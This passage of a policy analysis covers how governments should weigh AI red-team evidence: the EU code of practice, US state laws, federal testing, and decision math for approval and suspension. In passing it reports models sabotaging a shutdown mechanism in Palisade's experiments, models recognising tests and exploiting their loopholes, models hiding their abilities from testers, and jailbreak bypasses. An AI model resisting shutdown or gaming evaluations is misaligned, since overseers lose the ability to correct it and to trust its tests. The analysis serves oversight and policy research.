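The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the code that covers these tests. It requires them to have "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts:

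- **Internal validity:** the results are accurate for the conditions of the test. Companies can show this with large enough samples, repeated runs and measures of how often human judges agree.
- **External validity:** the results are a reasonable guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. Companies can document how the test differs from real use.
- **Reproducibility:** the same data, code and conditions give consistent results. Companies can have outsiders repeat the test or give the AI Office the materials.

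These standards address many of the weaknesses that Kaur and Chouldechova and colleagues found in published results. But the code gives its methods as examples and sets no minimum sample size or acceptable error rate for a judge. A company could claim that a clean result on 520 prompts was rigorous, and the AI Office would have to decide whether it was enough.

The code is more specific about testers' skill and resources. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the attackers the company is worried about, and must try to stop the model from hiding its abilities. The code's suggested minimum for most evaluations is 20 business days. Testers also need suitable access, which can include a version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

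Companies must use independent outside evaluators as well as their own teams, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is for a company that searches early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't appoint anyone qualified. That company must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is necessary if qualified evaluators are scarce, but companies could also use it to avoid outside evaluation by offering unattractive terms.

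The company must normally send the AI Office a report by the time it releases the model, redacted only where national security law requires it. The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to the model's systemic risks, explain how the company scored them, and include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can easily miss scoring errors. If a judge mislabelled 10% of the answers, five samples would include at least one mistake only 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). The AI Office has the right to ask for more samples, and would need 29 for a 95% chance of seeing a mistake.

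Under the code, a company that gets a bad result can go ahead only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and reassess, and if necessary hold back, restrict or recall the model. However, each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, including a safety margin, and justifies them to the AI Office. Two companies could therefore get the same red-team result and reach opposite decisions without breaking the code.

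Enforcement depends on whether the AI Office has enough experts to challenge those decisions. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the new enforcement team had 38 people. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had asked for 100 people in the office's safety unit alone. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

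### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on developers' own commitments. A company with annual revenue above $500 million that trains models with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

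The law doesn't prescribe a test or forbid release after a bad result. But a company that promises a test and skips it, or makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, can be fined up to $1 million. Companies can redact trade secrets and security information from what they publish, as long as they describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted information for five years.

New York's RAISE Act follows a similar plan. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers must register by the day the law takes effect. According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), fines can reach $1 million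 for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and an Illinois law, SB 315, also starts in 2027.

The New York law requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but a successful jailbreak in a test would not normally count as one. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) lists examples such as death or injury resulting from a loss of control or a theft of model weights. GAO's four successful campaigns harmed nobody, so they would not have triggered a report. Any report a developer does file is exempt from the state's public records law.

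New York is also building its own capacity to check developers' claims. It plans a research centre that will evaluate advanced models independently (Shanklin, 2026, *New York will independently test AI models*). On 17 November, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Companies still largely decide what happens after a failed test. At a New York City Council hearing in October, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not promise to automatically hold back models that failed independent safety tests, according to 張 (2026, *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*).

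### Federal tests and guidance

Congress has not passed a general law on AI testing. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, set up voluntary government tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says that agencies use a classified test to decide which models are "covered". Participating developers then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. According to Alston Privacy, the order disclaims any power to require a licence or advance approval.

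The federation objects that the director of the National Security Agency both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models, while government agencies keep the final decision. The administration's testing framework was also still unpublished on 10 September, though it had been finished in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Keeping a test of hacking ability secret is reasonable, because a developer could train a model to pass a published test, but secrecy is harder to justify for the rules on who decides and how a company can challenge a result.

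NIST's guidance is public but voluntary. In January 2025 CAISI, then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, published a second draft of its guidance on preventing misuse, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). A newer draft covers automated benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks that testers use to compare models. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026 and acknowledged that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

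NIST can also influence companies through government purchasing. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to support AI evaluations during procurement. A company that wants government customers may find such an evaluation hard to refuse, even if no law requires it.

### Five points of comparison

| Question | Cybersecurity | AI |
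|---|---|---|
| Is the tested version fixed? | Usually, if it is a numbered software release. A bank's live systems keep changing. | Yes for downloaded weights. An online service can change under the same name. |
| Can someone confirm a repair? | Often, by repeating the attack on the repaired version | Only in part. The old prompt may fail while similar ones still work. |
| Do flaws have shared names and scores? | Yes for most publicly known software flaws | Yes for some software-like flaws, but not for most jailbreaks |
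| Do data show which flaws attackers exploit? | Yes, though only for attacks that someone detects | Only selected cases |
| Does a supervisor see the full report? | It varies. EU financial authorities receive a summary. | The EU code requires a nearly unredacted report. California requires only a public summary. |

The EU code partly covers changes to models. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that seriously weakens its case that the model is safe, it must repeat the risk assessment and update its report before releasing the change. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. A company could still adjust a filter without telling anyone if it thought the effect was minor. The code requires companies to keep records of their evaluations for ten years, but it doesn't require them to keep a working copy of the version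 they tested.

To verify a repair, the tester needs new attacks as well as the old ones. Suppose 30 of 100 attacks succeed before the developer retrains the model, and 3 of 100 new attacks of the same kind succeed afterwards. The estimated success rate falls from 30% to 3%, with a 95% interval of about 0.6% to 8.5% for the new rate. This is good evidence of improvement, but the model still has the weakness.

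Under EU rules, the AI Office is supposed to get more information than the EU's financial supervisors do. But the financial supervisors also oversee the testing, whereas the AI Office mostly reads companies' accounts of tests they designed themselves, unless it runs its own evaluation. A complete report on badly chosen tests can be less useful than a summary of well-chosen ones.

### Should AI rules copy the cybersecurity model?

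One argument against copying the cybersecurity approach is that jailbreaks are not discrete bugs. OpenAI made this argument in 2023 when it excluded jailbreaks from its security bug bounty, saying that developers can't fix such problems individually. A software flaw usually comes from particular lines of code that a programmer can correct, whereas a model's tendency to comply with harmful requests is spread across billions of parameters. Counting each successful prompt as a separate flaw could produce thousands of identifiers for one weakness, but grouping them all as "jailbreaks" would be too broad to be useful.

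It can also be unclear what counts as a fix. A chemist and a poisoner may ask the same question, so stricter refusals protect potential victims but deny help to legitimate users. CISA lists an exploited flaw only if there is a clear remedy, and many jailbreaks would not meet that condition. The developer of an open-weight model also can't force anyone to install a safer version. Many people ignore ordinary software updates too, but they mainly endanger themselves, whereas someone who keeps an old model can use it to endanger others.

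These are good reasons not to give every jailbreak a CVE identifier, but much weaker reasons to reject the rest of the cybersecurity approach, which also deals with diffuse problems. For example, no patch can stop employees from reusing passwords or opening malicious emails. Threat-led tests of banks still include these weaknesses, and the bank has to report them and plan repairs even though they have no identifiers.

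AI developers could do the same now. They already count narrowly defined failures, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they offered bounties for universal jailbreaks. Without making developers publish their prompts, a regulator could require them to report the number of test campaigns, what counted as a success, how the system handled new attacks after a fix, and how often it wrongly refused requests.

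AEI argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument against writing a particular test or pass mark into law. But a standard list of facts to report would not go out of date with each new model, and without one, companies can satisfy a transparency law with summaries that nobody can compare.

Shared names and severity scores for flaws would be most useful for AI agents that handle email, money or files. Failures in these agents can cause the data leaks and unauthorised changes that CVSS already measures. A company can often limit the damage by restricting what an agent may do, even if it can't make the model resist every attack. The system is least suited to cases where a model gives out information about weapons, because their severity depends on how much the information would help someone cause harm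 (uplift), which testers can't determine from a transcript.

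## How strong must the evidence be before a government acts?

A government that reads a red-team report can mistakenly restrict a system that would have done little harm or leave a dangerous one alone. A higher standard of evidence leads to fewer needless restrictions but more missed dangers, so the right standard depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Public debate has mostly been about the broader idea that AI policy should be "evidence-based", which almost everyone accepts but people interpret very differently.

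### The case for a high bar

In September 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophic harm from advanced AI, saying that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had opposed the bill in an open letter, arguing that little scientific evidence showed advanced models would cause mass casualties. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote these and several similar statements, then argue against requiring too much evidence before governments act.

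Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of other computer systems. Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to policies based on estimated probabilities of disaster from future AI, because there is no past data to check such estimates against.

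Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors took a milder position in 2024. They reserved the high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies, which leaves room for lighter measures in the meantime. Supporters of this approach also want governments to help produce evidence by encouraging testing before release, making developers disclose more, monitoring harm after release and protecting outside researchers.

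Governments have some reason to be cautious about acting on alarming demonstrations. In Palisade's shutdown experiments, models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, but later tests suggested that conflicting instructions explained much of this behavior. If a legislature had rushed to outlaw a "survival instinct" in AI, it would have targeted the wrong cause.

### The case against waiting

Casper and colleagues reply that policymakers who rely only on existing evidence will neglect some risks, because that evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Some harms are also hard to study in a laboratory, and others have not happened yet. The space shuttle Challenger, for instance, flew nine successful missions before the tenth ended in disaster. Those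 nine successes were weak evidence of safety, because they were compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

Industries have also used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped its campaign of denial: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". They also find arguments like the doctor's in the debates over acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change.

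A demand for proof sometimes delays the company rather than the government. Drug regulators, for example, require proof before a company can sell a medicine. Tobacco is an imperfect precedent for acting on weak evidence, since the US Surgeon General had already concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The ozone layer is a better precedent, because scientists predicted the damage before anyone detected it. But the warnings proved right in all these cases, and a fair estimate of how often early warnings are right would also have to count the false alarms.

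Casper and colleagues add that five of the 2024 proposal's 17 authors had unlisted industry ties. A later note acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations. The unlisted ties are a reason to read the proposal critically, but they do not show that its argument is wrong.

Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma". A United Nations scientific panel similarly warned in July that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

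Waiting may not produce better evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. Some companies have already acted without proof of danger. In 2025, several added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

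### Rules that produce evidence

The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

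They propose 15 such measures, including registering models, reporting risk assessments, documenting shutdown procedures and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, the EU fully met nine of these in February 2025 and the United States met one. Many researchers outside this dispute want something similar. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which sets out points of agreement among AI researchers, recommends that policymakers establish reporting by leading developers to generate evidence.

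The remaining disagreement is mainly about rules that could keep a product off the market. For those decisions, "high" and "low" standards of evidence are too vague to be useful, but officials can calculate a standard from how much harm a wrong decision would cause.

### Approving a system after a clean test

Suppose a regulator must either approve a system or delay it after a test that found no failures. Let p be the probability, given the result, that the system is unsafe. Approval is the better choice when its expected cost is no higher than that of delay:

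p × cost of approving an unsafe system ≤ (1 − p) × cost of delaying a safe one

Let L be the cost of a wrong approval divided by the cost of a needless delay. Dividing both sides by (1 − p) and by the cost of a wrong approval gives:

p ÷ (1 − p) ≤ 1 ÷ L

The left side is the odds that the system is unsafe. If those odds were O before the test, they are O multiplied by the likelihood ratio afterwards. The regulator should therefore approve the system only if:

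likelihood ratio ≤ 1 ÷ (L × O)

Kaur works through an example in which a wrong approval is 100 times as harmful as a needless delay (L = 100) and the system is as likely to be unsafe as safe before testing (O = 1). The likelihood ratio must then fall to 0.01. If an acceptable system fails half as often as an unsafe one, reaching that ratio takes 915 trials without a failure when the unsafe system's failure rate is 1%, 9,204 when it is 0.1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%. The 520 prompts in AdvBench are too few even for the 1% rate.

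The standard also depends on what the regulator believed before the test. This table keeps L at 100:

| Probability of being unsafe before the test | Likelihood ratio needed | Clean trials at a 1% harm rate | Clean trials at a 0.01% harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 2 | 201 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 478 | 48,156 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 915 | 92,097 |
| 90% | 0.0011 | 1,351 | 136,038 |

Two officials can agree about the statistics of a test and still disagree about whether it was large enough, because they may have started with different beliefs about the system's safety. An official who starts out 99% sure that a system is safe needs hardly any testing.

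The number of trials required depends only weakly on L. At even odds and a 1% harm rate, raising L from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the number, from 915 to 1,829. A harm rate ten times lower requires about ten times as many trials. Officials can therefore use a rough estimate of L, but they need to decide how rare a failure they are trying to rule out.

Kaur keeps L at 100 for every harm rate, which makes sense only if the rarer failures are much worse. If each failure did the same damage, a system that failed once in 10,000 uses would do a hundredth of the damage of one that failed once in 100. L would then fall from 100 to 1, and at even odds the regulator could approve the system without testing it. The figure of 92,097 is therefore appropriate if the rare failure is catastrophic, but too high if it is minor, such as a rude answer.

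### Who should decide what a mistake costs?

Red-team tests can't measure L because it depends on how people weigh safety against the benefits of using AI. According to *Altman sets AI's harm threshold as checking moves outward* (Linford, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Politico in October that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for broad access. This argument for a lower L is worth considering, since a delay can keep a useful product from millions of people. But a developer bears much of the loss from a delay, while the public bears much of the harm from a wrong approval, so a developer has an incentive to set L too low.

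Under Kaur's reporting template, developers would publish L and O alongside the test result. A regulator could then substitute its own values and see whether the decision changed.

Besides running more trials, a regulator could meet the standard through repeated campaigns. If a campaign defeats 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, three campaigns that all fail to defeat a system would bring the likelihood ratio of unsafe to safe below 0.01, provided that different testers start from scratch each time. If an unsafe model is likely to recognise the test and hide its behaviour, the regulator would need other evidence as well.

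The regulator can also reduce the harm from a wrong approval by making the approval easier to reverse. If a limited release brought L down from 100 to 5, the number of clean trials needed at the 1% harm rate would fall from 915 to 320. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the US government's request, so that officials could assess its abilities before the public launch on 9 July. A developer cannot take back published weights, so for the same level of uncertainty, a regulator should demand more evidence before an open-weight release.

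### Suspending a system already on sale

The same reasoning applies to a product already in use. Suspending it is worthwhile if the harm this would prevent, multiplied by the probability that the product is dangerous, exceeds the losses to users and the company, multiplied by the probability that the product is safe.

Suppose suspending a dangerous product for a month would prevent 20 times as much harm as suspending a safe one would cause. The government should then suspend the product if the probability of danger is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. A permanent ban might cause ten times as much harm if the product is safe and prevent no more if it is dangerous, because the company could have fixed the flaw during the month. The ban would be justified only if the probability of danger were above 1 in 3.

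The US export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 show how quickly a government can act on a report of a single bypass. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials about the bypass on 12 June, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. That evening the government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5.

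Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order covered the company's foreign employees, so the company had to disable both models for every customer. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic said the bypass had exposed only minor flaws.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that access began returning on 1 July. By then Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases", according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, but that figure covers only this one technique.

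The government could reverse the order, and did within three weeks, which is an argument for acting before the evidence was complete. But the order was more disruptive than its wording implied, because it cut off American customers too. Anthropic had an interest in calling the flaws minor, and officials may have had evidence they did not share. Still, the public record does not show whether Fable 5 gave attackers anything they could not get from another model, which mattered most. If officials had no time to compare the models before the order, they could have done so and published the results soon afterwards.

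A government can reduce the influence of alarming headlines by deciding in advance which test results will trigger which response. In a foreword to Bengio and colleagues' report, India's information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, lists such "if-then" commitments among practical approaches to safety. People who disagree about whether a model will ever help a novice build a weapon may still agree on what to do if a test shows that it can.

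### Matching the evidence to the decision

A report with too little evidence to justify a ban may still have more than enough to justify a hearing. The table starts with the decision that would do the least harm if it were wrong.

| Decision | Cost if the evidence misleads | What the report must contain | Missing item that defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a hearing | Some time and unfair publicity | One failure, the product and date, and a check that the output was harmful | The check of the output |
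| Require disclosure | Paperwork and some risk of leaks | A confirmed failure, and a fact that officials need and only companies know | The fact that officials need |
| Require tests | Money and expert time across an industry, and possibly false reassurance | The same weakness in several products, and how often the proposed test detects it | The test's detection rate |
| Restrict a product | Users lose a useful product and the company loses income | Failures in the current version that the public uses, how much effort they took, and what the product adds to other tools | The comparison with other tools |

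Before legislators hold a hearing on a test result, someone needs to have checked the output, in case the judge that scored it was wrong. The legislators do not need a success rate or a second team's confirmation, because they can correct a misleading hearing by holding another one.

A disclosure rule needs more evidence because companies must keep complying with it. But requiring proof of widespread danger first would be self-defeating, since companies hold much of the evidence and have reasons not to write it down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible design flaw could help an opponent in court. A legislature therefore needs to show only that a particular fact is missing and would be useful, such as how many attacks succeeded in a company's own tests. If it doesn't show this, the rule may make companies report information that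 nobody uses.

Opponents worry that disclosure will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of evidence. Their claim that the costs of registration are "practically negligible" is less convincing, because a small company would notice them more than OpenAI would. A threshold based on computing power can exempt small developers, although computing power is a poor measure of risk. If the threshold covers a company that poses little risk, a disclosure rule would create unnecessary paperwork, while a rule that blocks releases could keep a harmless product off the market.

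Mandatory tests cost more, and a bad one can also do harm. If a test rarely finds the flaw it is meant to find, companies will pass it and advertise the result, and officials may stop looking for the flaw. A report in favour of mandatory testing therefore has to include the test's detection rate. An expiry date would also help, because legislators would have to review the test before renewing the requirement.

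The comparison with other tools matters for a restriction because removing one product prevents little harm if its users can immediately switch to another. In an emergency, a government could suspend a product before making that comparison, as long as it set an end date and used the time to get the missing evidence.

### One report, four decisions

Suppose a university team tests whether a chatbot will explain how to disable the safety systems at a water-treatment plant. The team sets the rules in advance and runs 40 separate campaigns of up to eight hours each. Five succeed, a rate of 12.5% with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 27%. Two water engineers confirm that the instructions in all five answers would work.

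The team publishes its method and the outcome of every campaign, but withholds the prompts. It tested only one product and did not check how easily people could find the same information elsewhere. By the time the report comes out in June, the company has updated the chatbot. It says it tested the original version "extensively" but gives no figures.

The report is strong enough to justify a hearing. Experts have confirmed five failures in a named product, and legislators can ask the company what it has changed since March.

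**Requiring disclosure.** The report is also strong enough evidence for a disclosure rule, because the company has its own test results and nobody outside can tell whether it knew about the weakness. A legislature could require developers to publish how many test campaigns they ran, how many succeeded and whether they tested again after an update. If this company and its rivals already published those figures, the report would give no reason for a new rule.

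**Requiring tests.** The report is not yet strong enough to justify a rule for the whole industry, because it covers only one product. But it shows how large a useful test would have to be. Each campaign had about a 12.5% chance of finding the chatbot's weakness, so a required test with only one campaign would pass an equally weak product about 87.5% of the time. A 95% chance of detection would take 23 campaigns, or up to 184 hours of work. If the true success rate were at the bottom of the interval, the same chance of detection would take about 70 campaigns and up to 560 hours.

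The regulator could pay for 23 campaigns on each of four rival products, which would take up to 736 hours in total. If several products had the same weakness, a testing rule would be reasonable. If none did, dealing with the one company would make more sense.

The report is too weak to justify restricting the product. The team would probably have obtained workable instructions from the chatbot whether or not a search engine could supply them just as easily. The result is therefore little evidence that the chatbot makes an attack easier, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. The company also no longer sells the version that the team tested.

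Officials could fill both gaps fairly quickly by running the withheld prompts and some new campaigns on the current version, and by asking people without engineering training to look for the same instructions with a search engine and rival chatbots. If the current version still failed and the other tools were much less helpful, officials would have good grounds to suspend that version until the company fixed the problem. If people found the instructions elsewhere within an hour, a suspension would protect almost nobody, and the water companies would need to change their safety systems.
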